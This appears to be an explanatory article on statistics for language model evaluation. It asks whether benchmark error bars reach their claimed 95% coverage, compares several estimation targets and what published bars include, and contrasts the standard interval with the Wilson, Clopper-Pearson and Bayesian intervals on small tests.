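# Do error bars on language model benchmarks cover the true score as often as they claim?

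## What does a 95% error bar on a benchmark score promise?

A language model benchmark is a list of items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators give every item to a model, score each answer (usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), and report the mean. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right scores 80%. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide whether a new training method works.

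The same model would have scored a little differently on another set of questions. It might also score differently on the same questions tomorrow, because language models usually produce their answers partly by chance. An error bar puts a size on that variation. It rests on the standard error (SE), which is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the measurement many times. In practice evaluators run the test once or a few times and estimate the SE from the spread of the item scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual recipe: take the variance of the item scores, divide by the number of items n, and take the square root. When every item counts 0 or 1 and the mean score is p, this becomes

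SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the model with 400 right answers out of 500, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Evaluators use the central limit theorem to turn the SE into an interval. Under this theorem, the average of many independent quantities roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so evaluators report the score plus or minus 1.96 SE, here about 76.5% to 83.5%. Statisticians call this the normal-approximation interval or, for a proportion, the Wald interval. The approximation needs a fair number of items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are usually too short on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

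The 95% is the claimed success rate of the method that produces the error bar. If evaluators repeated the whole measurement 100 times and computed a new interval each time, about 95 of those intervals should contain the target, the quantity being estimated. This claimed rate is called the nominal coverage. The actual coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the target, and it can be much lower or somewhat higher than the nominal coverage.

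The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the target. It is not the probability that the interval from 76.5% to 83.5% contains it, because the target is a fixed number that this interval either contains or misses. Someone who knows that the same model scored 90% on three similar tests has good reason to suspect a miss, even while accepting that the method works 95 times in 100. To say how probable it is that a particular interval contains the target, an evaluator needs a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, an explicit statement of what the evaluator believed before seeing the data.

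### Four possible targets

To check coverage, we must first decide what quantity the interval should contain. "The model's true performance" can mean at least four quantities, which differ in what changes from one imagined repetition of the evaluation to the next.

The narrowest target, the *fixed-items target*, is the model's average score on exactly these items over endless runs of the same test. Only the randomness in the model's answers counts as error. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) discusses an extreme case, a model that always solves 50 of 100 items and always fails the other 50. It scores 50% on every run, so for this target the score has no error. The usual formula still gives an SE of 5 points and an interval from about 40% to 60%.

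That interval makes sense for the *item-population target*, the expected score on all the items that the test stands for. Miller's framework starts from this reading. It asks evaluators to suppose that the questions on a test are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions, and it takes the mean score over that whole population as the thing to estimate, the skill behind the score. Miller writes the score on item i as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that item and ε is the chance deviation on this particular run. The variance of the benchmark score then has two parts:

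Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[Var(ε)]) / n.

Var(x) reflects which items were drawn for the test, and E[Var(ε)] is the answer noise averaged over items. The usual formula uses the spread of the raw item scores, so it includes both parts. This is right for estimating the model's average score over the population of items. For its average score on these fixed items, only the answer noise is error, so the same bar is too wide.

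In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Wang argues that even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, B is not reliably better, because the luck of which questions were chosen moves such a count by about 5 in either direction. In that case, B is certainly better by two on those 100 questions, but how the models would compare on other questions is uncertain.

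In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two quantities official names. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in it "generalized accuracy". The report evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's overview plots the results for one of them, GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Intervals from the simple method (mean score, with the standard deviation over √n as its SE) are much wider than benchmark accuracy requires. They are valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can narrow them by running each item more often or, with further assumptions, by fitting a statistical model of item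 difficulty. The methods give nearly the same point estimates but can support different conclusions, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Wang and Ye differ on how often an evaluator should want the score on the fixed items. Wang sees little use for it except where those particular items matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public, or a famous open problem. Ye lists more uses, including reporting performance on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. Wang seems closer to how people read scores, since hardly anyone who hears that a model solved 80% of a set of math problems cares about those particular problems. But the super-population is often a convenient fiction. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode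 programming problems, and they concede that these are a near-complete list from one time window, not a random sample. They call the population reading an idealization and report intervals for both targets. An evaluator who prefers the wider bar, for the super-population, has to assume something about where the items came from that the test data cannot confirm.

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and, where another language model grades the answers, the choice of judge. The *settings target* is the expected score over the item population and over all reasonable choices of this kind. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, aims at a version of it, the average over "all items and prompts that might have been drawn". This target can depend heavily on which choices count as reasonable.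 In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differences between four prompt wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the score. Messing left out a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many answers that broke off too early to score. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Evaluators normally pick the judge and the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) on purpose, so Messing treats them as fixed choices rather than draws from a population.

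Researchers who compare training methods need another quantity, the *recipe target*, which is the expected score of a training recipe over its random seeds. These seeds are numbers that set things like the starting weights and the order of the training data, so runs with different seeds produce different models. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of retrained copies of the early language model BERT, proposed a way to account for the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set together. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed data with replacement. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the usual error bar on the benchmark was ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs of the same recipe was roughly twice as large, even though the seed changed only the shuffling of the data and the starting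 values of a small set of added weights.

This variation is irrelevant to someone choosing between two finished models. Wang warns against using it as a general standard, because an unlucky seed can ruin a training run, and the lower score then reflects a worse model rather than measurement error.

### How far coverage falls when the bar is too short

A bar that leaves out a source of variation is too short, and a simple rule gives the resulting coverage. Suppose that the estimate is unbiased and roughly normal around the target, with true standard error σ. Suppose further that the evaluators report an SE of r × σ, where r is some fraction. Their interval contains the target whenever the estimate lies within 1.96 × r × σ of it. Dividing by σ turns this into a question about a standard normal variable Z: how often does Z lie between −1.96r and 1.96r? With Φ for the normal distribution function,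 which gives the probability that Z falls below a given value, the answer is

coverage = 2 × Φ(1.96 × r) − 1.

| Reported SE as a fraction of the true SE (r) | Actual coverage of a 95% bar | Misses per 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.33 | 48% | 52 |

Variances add but standard errors do not, so r is the square root of the share of the variance that the bar includes. A bar that includes a quarter of the variance is half as long as it should be and misses the true score about one time in three.

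By this rule, the same bar can be too wide for one target and too narrow for another. The 500-item test had a reported SE of 1.8 points. For the median model in the LeetCode data of Zhou and colleagues, 74% of the variance in single answers lay between problems and 26% was answer noise. If the 500 items split the same way, the true SE for the fixed items is 0.9 points, so the bar is twice as wide as it needs to be and almost always covers the true score. For the item population, it covers 95% of the time. If switching between reasonable prompts also moves this model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true SE for the settings target is √(1.8² + 2²) = 2.7 points, r is 0.67, and coverage drops to 81%.

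A bigger test makes coverage worse. With 2,000 items, the reported standard error shrinks to 0.9 points but the variation between prompts stays the same, so coverage drops to 58%.

Those prompt figures are invented, but Messing observed the same decline in coverage in real data. Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Three judge models scored every match under five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the mean over all fifteen combinations as the true score. Error bars computed from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage was 78% with 2,000 matches, which by the rule corresponds to a bar 0.63 times the proper length.

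Zhou and colleagues provide a direct check of the rule. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 99 problems with five runs per problem, using success rates patterned on real models, and computed several 95% intervals on each. These are the results for a simulated model patterned on Qwen-Plus:

| How the interval treats the data | Width (points) | Coverage, fixed items | Coverage, item population |
|---|---|---|---|
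| 495 runs as 495 independent items | 8.4 | 100.0% | 66.6% |
| One average per problem, 99 in all | 17.1 | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| Answer noise only | 4.1 | 93.6% | 34.7% |

The interval that pools all 495 runs suits neither target. It is 0.49 times as wide as the interval built from problem averages, so the rule predicts that it covers the population mean 66.4% of the time, and in the simulation it did so 66.6% of the time. For two other simulated models, the rule predicts 71.4% and 62.1%, and the simulation gave 71.5% and 60.2%. The 1.9-point gap for the last model is within the simulation's noise.

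The assumption that the estimate is unbiased matters as much as the length of the bar. A bias of one true standard error reduces the coverage of a bar of the correct length to 83%, and a bias of two reduces it to 48%. Coverage can fall much further when the interval estimates the wrong quantity. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post on the job site's engineering blog, simulated a model whose single answers are right 70% of the time. One method built its interval from the most common answer across several runs on each of 200 inputs. The interval contained 70% in 6.7% of trials with three runs per input, and in 0.0% with five. The most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer (78% of the time for three runs, in a simplified version with two labels), so these intervals were centered around a higher number than 70%.

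### How researchers measure coverage

The most common check is a simulation in which the true score is known. Anglin (2026) describes a typical one in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The researcher fixes a true success rate, say 0.8, simulates many tests of a given size at that rate, computes an interval from each test, and counts how many intervals contain 0.8. Anglin did this for test sizes from 10 to 250 and true rates from 0.5 to 0.95. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is itself an estimate. Indeed calculates that with 2,000 simulated tests its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2000), or about half a percentage point, so a result of 94.3% may differ from 95% only by chance.

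Simulation can test coverage for any target, because the researcher sets the true score. Its results apply to real benchmarks only to the extent that those benchmarks resemble the simulated data. A simulation with independent items, for example, cannot show how error bars perform when real items share a source. In Indeed's simulation, the inputs differed so little in difficulty that only 2.5% of the variance was between inputs, while the blog's estimates of that share from real benchmark data ranged from about 0 to 90%.

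Other researchers use a large pool of real results instead of simulated data. They treat the score on the whole pool as the truth, draw many small tests from it, and count how often the interval from a small test contains the pool's score. Because the items are real, no one has to assume a distribution for their difficulties and quirks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, did this with public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. With 40 tasks drawn at random, the ordinary interval covered the 500-task score 95% of the time.

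But a finite pool can make the interval's coverage look better than it would be on new items. If a test uses a large part of the pool, any two draws overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than scores on new items would. For simple random draws of n items from a pool of N, the part of the SE that comes from the choice of items is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), which is 0.96 for 40 tasks out of 500 and 0.71 for half the pool. Qiu saw this effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school math problems generated from templates. When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, out of a pool of 250 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points, whereas the ordinary formula gave about 3.4. Coverage was 99%, but this doesn't show that the interval would do as well on new templates. Pool studies also don't measure coverage for items, prompts or judges outside the pool. This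 limit applies to Messing's Arena study too, because its true score is an average over three particular judges and five particular prompts.

Replication checks the interval against new items from outside the pool. A team writes a second test to the same specification, runs the same model on it, and compares the new score with the old interval. This can expose problems that neither a simulation nor a pool would reveal, such as old items that had leaked into the training data. The new score has sampling error of its own, so the difference between scores on two equally large tests has a standard deviation of √2 times the SE, and a sound 95% interval should contain the second score only about 83% of the time. A miss can also mean that the new items are harder, in which case the two tests sample different populations and the miss does not show that the interval is too short. Replications are few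 because writing a test is expensive. Running twenty models on the new test does not supply twenty independent trials, because all twenty face the same items and an unusually hard batch lowers every score.

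## What kinds of error bars do papers, leaderboards and AI companies report?

Most benchmark papers report no error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. Of these, 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. The figure is approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across the questionnaire. It includes papers that gave only an uncertainty estimate, though it is sometimes quoted as the share that ran statistical tests.

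Press releases and company blog posts have also largely replaced conference papers as the place where most people see scores, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), which collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results from developers and outside evaluators, checking for test settings rather than error bars. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the audit had results from both the developer and an outside party. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outside records contained 16.6% of them on average. So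 even when a score has an error bar, readers often cannot tell what settings were used to obtain it.

### What the published bars measure

When AI companies draw error bars, they mostly draw plus or minus one SE, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026), a post by a computer scientist who develops statistical software for evaluations. These bars have a nominal coverage of only about 68%, because a normally distributed estimate falls within one SE of its mean 68% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, uses them in its main charts and calls them confidence intervals. A reader who takes them for 95% intervals would expect them to miss the true score 5 times in 100, but they would miss it about 32 times even if the SE were exactly right.

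Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and it reports a score of 0.55 ± 0.03 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the 0.03 is an SE, as in the charts, it must include variation from the choice of questions, because answer noise alone cannot produce an SE above 0.009 over 16 runs of 198 questions. The error bar would then suit the item-population target. Anthropic had reported 0.65 for the same model, which is more than three of these SEs higher. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, which its error bar does not include.

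Bars of 1.96 SE are older but now less common in company charts. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave 95% intervals from the binomial formula, which also suit the item-population target. In 2026, Arawjo had come across only one report with 95% bars, from METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

Other publishers use the bootstrap, whose target depends on what they redraw. Messing notes that Arena-Hard, a test of 500 user queries, redraws the queries 100 times. This imitates a new set of queries, so the interval suits the item-population target. But with only 100 redraws, each end of a 95% interval usually depends on the two or three most extreme results. Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this means redrawing the attempts at each problem while keeping the problems the same,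 which measures only answer noise and suits the fixed-items target. Arawjo points out that readers can't tell from the label whether the bars show a standard error or an interval, or at what confidence level.

Evaluators who run a whole test several times can also report the standard deviation of the run scores, which describes how far a single run typically lands from the model's average on these items. The SE of the average of k runs is this standard deviation divided by √k. An unlabeled "±" could mean any of these quantities. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, prints "±" without a label, and its full leaderboard calls the number only a "range".

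The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the model with 80% on a 500-item test takes the test five times, and that 74% of the variance in single answers lies between items, as for the median model in the LeetCode data of Zhou and colleagues. These are the bars that an evaluator could print from the same results, assuming that the SEs are estimated correctly:

| Bar | Length on each side (points) | Coverage, fixed items | Coverage, item population |
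|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SE, computed over items | 1.6 | 100% | 68% |
| 1.96 SE over items, or a 95% bootstrap over items | 3.1 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation of the run scores | 0.9 | 97% | 43% |
| 1 SE of the average run, items fixed | 0.4 | 68% | 20% |
| 1.96 SE of the average run, or a 95% bootstrap within items | 0.8 | 95% | 38% |

The longest bar is more than seven times as long as the shortest. Its 95% coverage of the true score for the item population depends on the items being sampled at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks chose any of their items at random, and 12.3% used only data that was easily available.

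### Ratings and composite scores

Some leaderboards rate models from pairwise comparisons, in which a person or a judge model sees two answers and picks the better one. The leaderboard fits a statistical model in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes one such rating, GDPval-AA, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, updated in November 2026. Each model does each of 220 professional tasks once. For each comparison of two submissions, the company draws one of three judge models to pick the winner.

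GDPval-AA ratings have 95% intervals from the sandwich estimator, which computes standard errors from the observed scatter of the results around the fitted model. In its basic form, the estimator treats every comparison as independent, but a language model has only one submission per task, which can enter many comparisons. Adding comparisons shortens the interval without averaging out a lucky submission or an unusual set of tasks. Unless the company groups the comparisons by task, the interval suits a narrow version of the fixed-items target, the rating of these particular submissions under these three judges.

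Chatbot Arena and the image and video ratings from Artificial Analysis are based on human votes and also come with 95% intervals. Chatbot Arena collects about 8,000 votes per model on average, and Messing explains that its intervals reflect random variation in which votes come in. They can suit an item-population target if the population is the prompts and preferences of the site's users, but they do not account for developers choosing which version of a model to publish. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on the site and published only the one with the highest score. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the winner's 95% interval would have contained its true rating only about 50% of the time (0.975 to the power of 27), because the interval misses whenever the largest of the 27 errors exceeds 1.96 SE.

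Many readers see only a composite score that averages several benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model on its composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine evaluations, and the company lists how many questions each one has and how often it repeats them. From these counts a reader can work out a rough SE for the item population. Three of the nine are small pass-or-fail tests:

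| Test | Items | Runs per item | Weight in the index | SE if the model solves half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing tasks) | 70 | 3 | 15% | 5.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 66 | 3 | 10% | 5.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 40 | 5 | 10% | 7.0 |

The last column again assumes that 74% of the variance lies between items. Multiplying each SE by its weight and taking the square root of the sum of squares gives a combined SE of 1.2 index points. These three tests would therefore produce a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points, not counting any error from the other 65% of the index. More runs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of this variance comes from the choice of tasks.

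### Which sources of variation benchmarks include

Messing checked what six widely used benchmarks include in the uncertainty that they report themselves:

| Benchmark | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Nothing | Items, prompt, temperature |
| SWE-bench | Nothing | Items, prompt, temperature |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | Nothing | Items, prompt, temperature |
| AILuminate (safety of answers) | Items | Prompt, temperature; uses a fixed group of judge models |
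| AlpacaEval (answers compared with a reference model's) | Items | Prompt, temperature, judge |
| Chatbot Arena | Items (votes) | Prompt, temperature |

The entry for AILuminate is doubtful, because a longer survey in Messing's appendix does not list it as accounting for variation between items. According to the appendix, AILuminate's technical paper derives bounds from the error rates of its judge models, while the public leaderboard shows only a grade.

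The longer survey covers ten benchmarks and leaderboards and three studies that used language models to label text. Only AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and HELM (a broad collection of tests from Stanford) get full credit for reporting an interval. All four intervals account only for the choice of items or votes, so none is built for the settings target. Even HELM gets no credit for prompt variation, although it runs each test with three different selections of worked examples in the prompt.

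Messing's survey covers what the benchmarks' creators report, and other evaluators may report more. For example, SWE-bench has no official error bar, but Epoch AI runs a version of it and adds its usual error bar of one standard error.

### What evaluation software computes by default

The one-SE bar is probably popular partly because of the software evaluators use. Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that Epoch uses, normally reports a standard error next to the accuracy. To get a clustered standard error, which allows items from the same source to be correlated, the evaluator has to name the variable that groups the items. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a common tool for testing open models, also prints one SE after each score, computed as if the items were independent.

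A newer Python library, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), offers better intervals for small tests but also treats items as independent by default. Its basic function gives a Wilson or exact binomial interval for right-or-wrong scores and a bootstrap interval for other scores. An evaluator whose questions share a reading passage, or who has several answers to each question, must call a separate function that resamples whole clusters. Chandrahas tested the library's bootstrap intervals in 200 simulated trials and found coverage in the expected range. But a coverage estimate from 200 trials has an SE of about 1.5 points, so these were too few to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

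Evaluators also have to choose which accuracy they want to estimate, because software cannot settle that for them. NIST's *New Report*, an online overview of AI 800-3, criticizes evaluators for averaging question scores without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, which need different interval methods. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, show why the distinction matters. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each Formal Fallacies question, but their performance varied more between questions on the table task.

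If a model scores 83% on both tasks, with one run and the same number of questions on each, the binomial formula gives both scores the same error bar. That error bar is too wide for benchmark accuracy on both tasks, and more so on the table questions, because less of the variance there is answer noise.

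## Do standard intervals reach 95% when test questions are independent?

The easiest case for an error bar is a single model that answers each question once, where the questions are unrelated and every answer is right or wrong. Suppose evaluators draw n questions at random from a large population, and the model's accuracy over that population is p. The questions may differ in difficulty, but each draw has the same probability p of giving a right answer. The number of right answers, x, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

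When questions are independent, we can calculate coverage exactly for any true accuracy p and number of questions n. We go through every possible number of correct answers x, compute the interval an evaluator would report, and add up the probabilities of those x whose interval contains p. Even then, the normal-approximation interval often covers the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. The shortfall is small for a model that gets half the questions right and large for one that gets almost all of them right.

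### Why the standard interval fails near 0% and 100%

When a model with a true accuracy of 90% takes a 30-item test, the standard interval contains 90% only if the model gets between 23 and 28 items right, which happens 80.9% of the time.

With 29 right answers, the score is 96.7% and the SE is 3.3 points. The interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%, so it includes accuracies above 100% but misses the true one. With 30 right answers, the SE is zero and the interval is the single point 100%, which also misses the true accuracy. The model gets 29 right in 14.1% of tests and all 30 right in 4.2%. The interval falls too low only when the model gets 22 or fewer right, which happens in 0.8% of tests.

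The true SE here is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, whatever the model scores on the test. But evaluators do not know p, so they use the observed score p̂ = x/n in the formula instead, and p̂(1 − p̂) shrinks as the score approaches 100%. A lucky test therefore produces both a higher score and a shorter interval, which is why almost all the intervals that miss the true accuracy are too high. The whole interval lies above the true accuracy in 18.4% of tests, about 24 times as often as it lies below.

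Bowyer and colleagues computed 95% intervals for models on two small public tests: 20 tool-use tasks from the software company LangChain and the 15 problems of AIME II, a 2025 math competition. On both tests, some standard intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

### Three intervals that avoid the problem

The Wilson interval comes from a small change in the reasoning. Instead of computing one SE from the score, the evaluator considers each possible true accuracy p in turn and asks whether the score lies within 1.96 SE of it, using the SE that would hold if p were true:

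|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n), with z = 1.96.

The interval consists of all values of p that pass. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

center = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

Since z² is about 3.84, the center is the score the model would have with roughly four more items on the test, half of them right and half wrong. This pulls the interval strongly toward 50% on a small test but hardly at all on a large one. The term z²/(4n) keeps the width above zero when every answer is right. The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies this by adding two right and two wrong answers to the data and then using the standard formula.

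The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end L is the accuracy at which a model would get x or more items right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end U is the accuracy at which a model would get x or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Both ends can be read off the beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

L = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

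U = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

L is 0 when no answer is right, and U is 1 when every answer is right. This interval covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time for every p and n.

The third method is Bayesian. Before the test, the evaluator treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). After x right answers out of n, the posterior distribution of the accuracy is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds ½ instead of 1 to each count.

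These are the 95% intervals that the four methods give for a 30-item test, in percent:

| Right answers | Standard | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 79.3 to 100.7 | 74.4 to 96.5 | 73.5 to 97.9 | 74.2 to 96.4 |
| 29 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 82.8 to 99.9 | 83.3 to 99.2 |
| 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.4 to 100 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

For the model with a true accuracy of 90%, the Wilson and Beta posterior intervals both contain that value whenever the model answers 24 or more questions correctly, so their coverage is 97.4%. The Clopper-Pearson interval also contains it when the model answers 23 correctly, which raises its coverage to 99.2%.

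None of the standard intervals covers the true score exactly 95% of the time, because a test has a limited number of possible scores. A 30-question test, for example, has only 31. The interval calculated from each possible score either contains the true score or misses it, so coverage can only change in jumps.

### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 tests in all. Across five repeats with different random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

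The standard interval covered the true score less than 95% of the time at every test size. With 100 items, its coverage was 92.5%, the same as an interval of ±1.78 standard errors would have if the score were exactly normally distributed. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even in the smallest tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. Many researchers use it because it does not assume a normal distribution, but it cannot help here because it estimates variation only from the observed answers. If a model gets 29 of 30 items right, the tests redrawn from those answers average 29 right and have the same spread as the standard formula gives. If the model gets all 30 right, every redrawn test is also perfect and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws per interval,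 so the shortfall did not come from too few redraws.

In 2026, two further simulation studies reached similar conclusions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared about a dozen methods on tests of 10 to 100 items. The simulated models had success rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small tests from pools of real benchmark results, including those of six models on nine benchmarks.

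Arawjo ranked the methods by interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, if it does. For right-or-wrong items, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals had the lowest scores on the simulated data and good coverage on both kinds of data. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases, and Arawjo advises against them for tests with fewer than 100 items.

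For graded scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends computing an ordinary interval on the logit scale, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The interval's ends are then converted back, so they always fall between 0 and 1. This method consistently held its nominal coverage.

Anglin studied text classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories and researchers compare its labels with those of human experts. When the true rate of correct labels was 95% and the test had 20 texts, both the standard interval and the simplest bootstrap interval covered that rate about 66% of the time. With 10 texts, they covered it about 40% of the time. Coverage was that low with 10 texts because a model that is right 95% of the time labels all 10 correctly in 60% of tests, and both intervals then have zero width and miss the true rate.

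Samples of ten or twenty texts matter because, as Anglin points out, an estimate often uses far fewer texts than the dataset contains. Recall, for example, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, so it depends only on the texts that contain the concept. If 5% of 400 texts express suicidal thoughts, the estimate of recall uses 20 texts.

Anglin also found that the bootstrap can be repaired by adding one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer to the data before resampling, so that even a perfect score produces some variation. With this change, coverage was about 95% or higher at every accuracy and test size in the study. When two of each were added, coverage sometimes fell to 25% with fewer than 50 texts and true rates of 90% or 95%, because the intervals were too low.

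### What an average over all accuracies hides

The 92.5% in the study by Bowyer and colleagues is an average over models of every accuracy from 0% to 100%. Few evaluators face such a mixture. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage at particular accuracies:

| True accuracy | Standard, 30 items | Wilson, 30 items | Standard, 100 items | Wilson, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
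| 90% | 80.9% | 97.4% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 78.2% | 93.9% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 45.4% | 97.8% | 86.6% | 94.9% |

The standard interval is about as good as the Wilson interval when a model's true score is 50%, but when the true score is 98% and the test has only 30 items, the standard interval misses that score more than half the time.

Accuracies within 3 points of 0% or 100% make up only 6% of the range that Bowyer and colleagues sampled. On a 100-item test, the standard interval's coverage averages about 68% at those accuracies, which accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.5 points by which the overall average falls short of 95%. The overall average therefore somewhat understates coverage for models with middling scores and greatly overstates it for models near the top. Scores near the top are common because, as Bowyer and colleagues note, many models have largely saturated the big, relatively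 simple benchmarks.

The good result for the Bayesian interval should also be interpreted with caution, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. The posterior is then exactly the distribution of true accuracies among tests with a given score. A 95% credible interval must therefore have an average coverage of 95% at any test size, and a different result would have indicated a bug in the code.

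The ablations are a fairer test. Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior in the interval but drew the true accuracies from three other distributions, concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The mismatch made the credible intervals too wide, but the effect faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. The results were much the same when they fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 tests for each. So the uniform prior seems safe for ordinary use, though it does not guarantee 95% coverage for every model. With 10 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, the exact coverage of both the Beta posterior and the Wilson interval is 91.4%.

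Both methods cover the true score less reliably when it is very close to 100%. The uniform-prior interval never includes 100%. After 100 right answers out of 100, it ends at 99.97%, so it would always miss the true score of a model that never fails. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) avoid this problem by extending the Jeffreys interval to 100% whenever every answer is right.

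The Wilson interval includes 100% after a perfect score, but it can miss the true accuracy when a very reliable model makes a single mistake. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage in large tests falls to about 84% when the expected number of wrong answers is about 0.18, as it is for a model with 99.82% accuracy on 100 questions. Such a model makes at least one mistake in about 16% of tests, and even one mistake puts the upper end of the interval below the true accuracy.

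With very few observations, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95% at success rates further from 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts this interval for the success rate of a computer-operating AI agent over repeated runs, because the standard interval shrinks to zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. The paper describes the Wilson interval's coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs, even for extreme success rates. This is too optimistic for some rates. If the agent's true success rate is 95%, the interval from three runs contains it only when all three succeed, so coverage is 85.7%. The standard interval's coverage would be 14%, because it misses the true rate whenever all three runs succeed.

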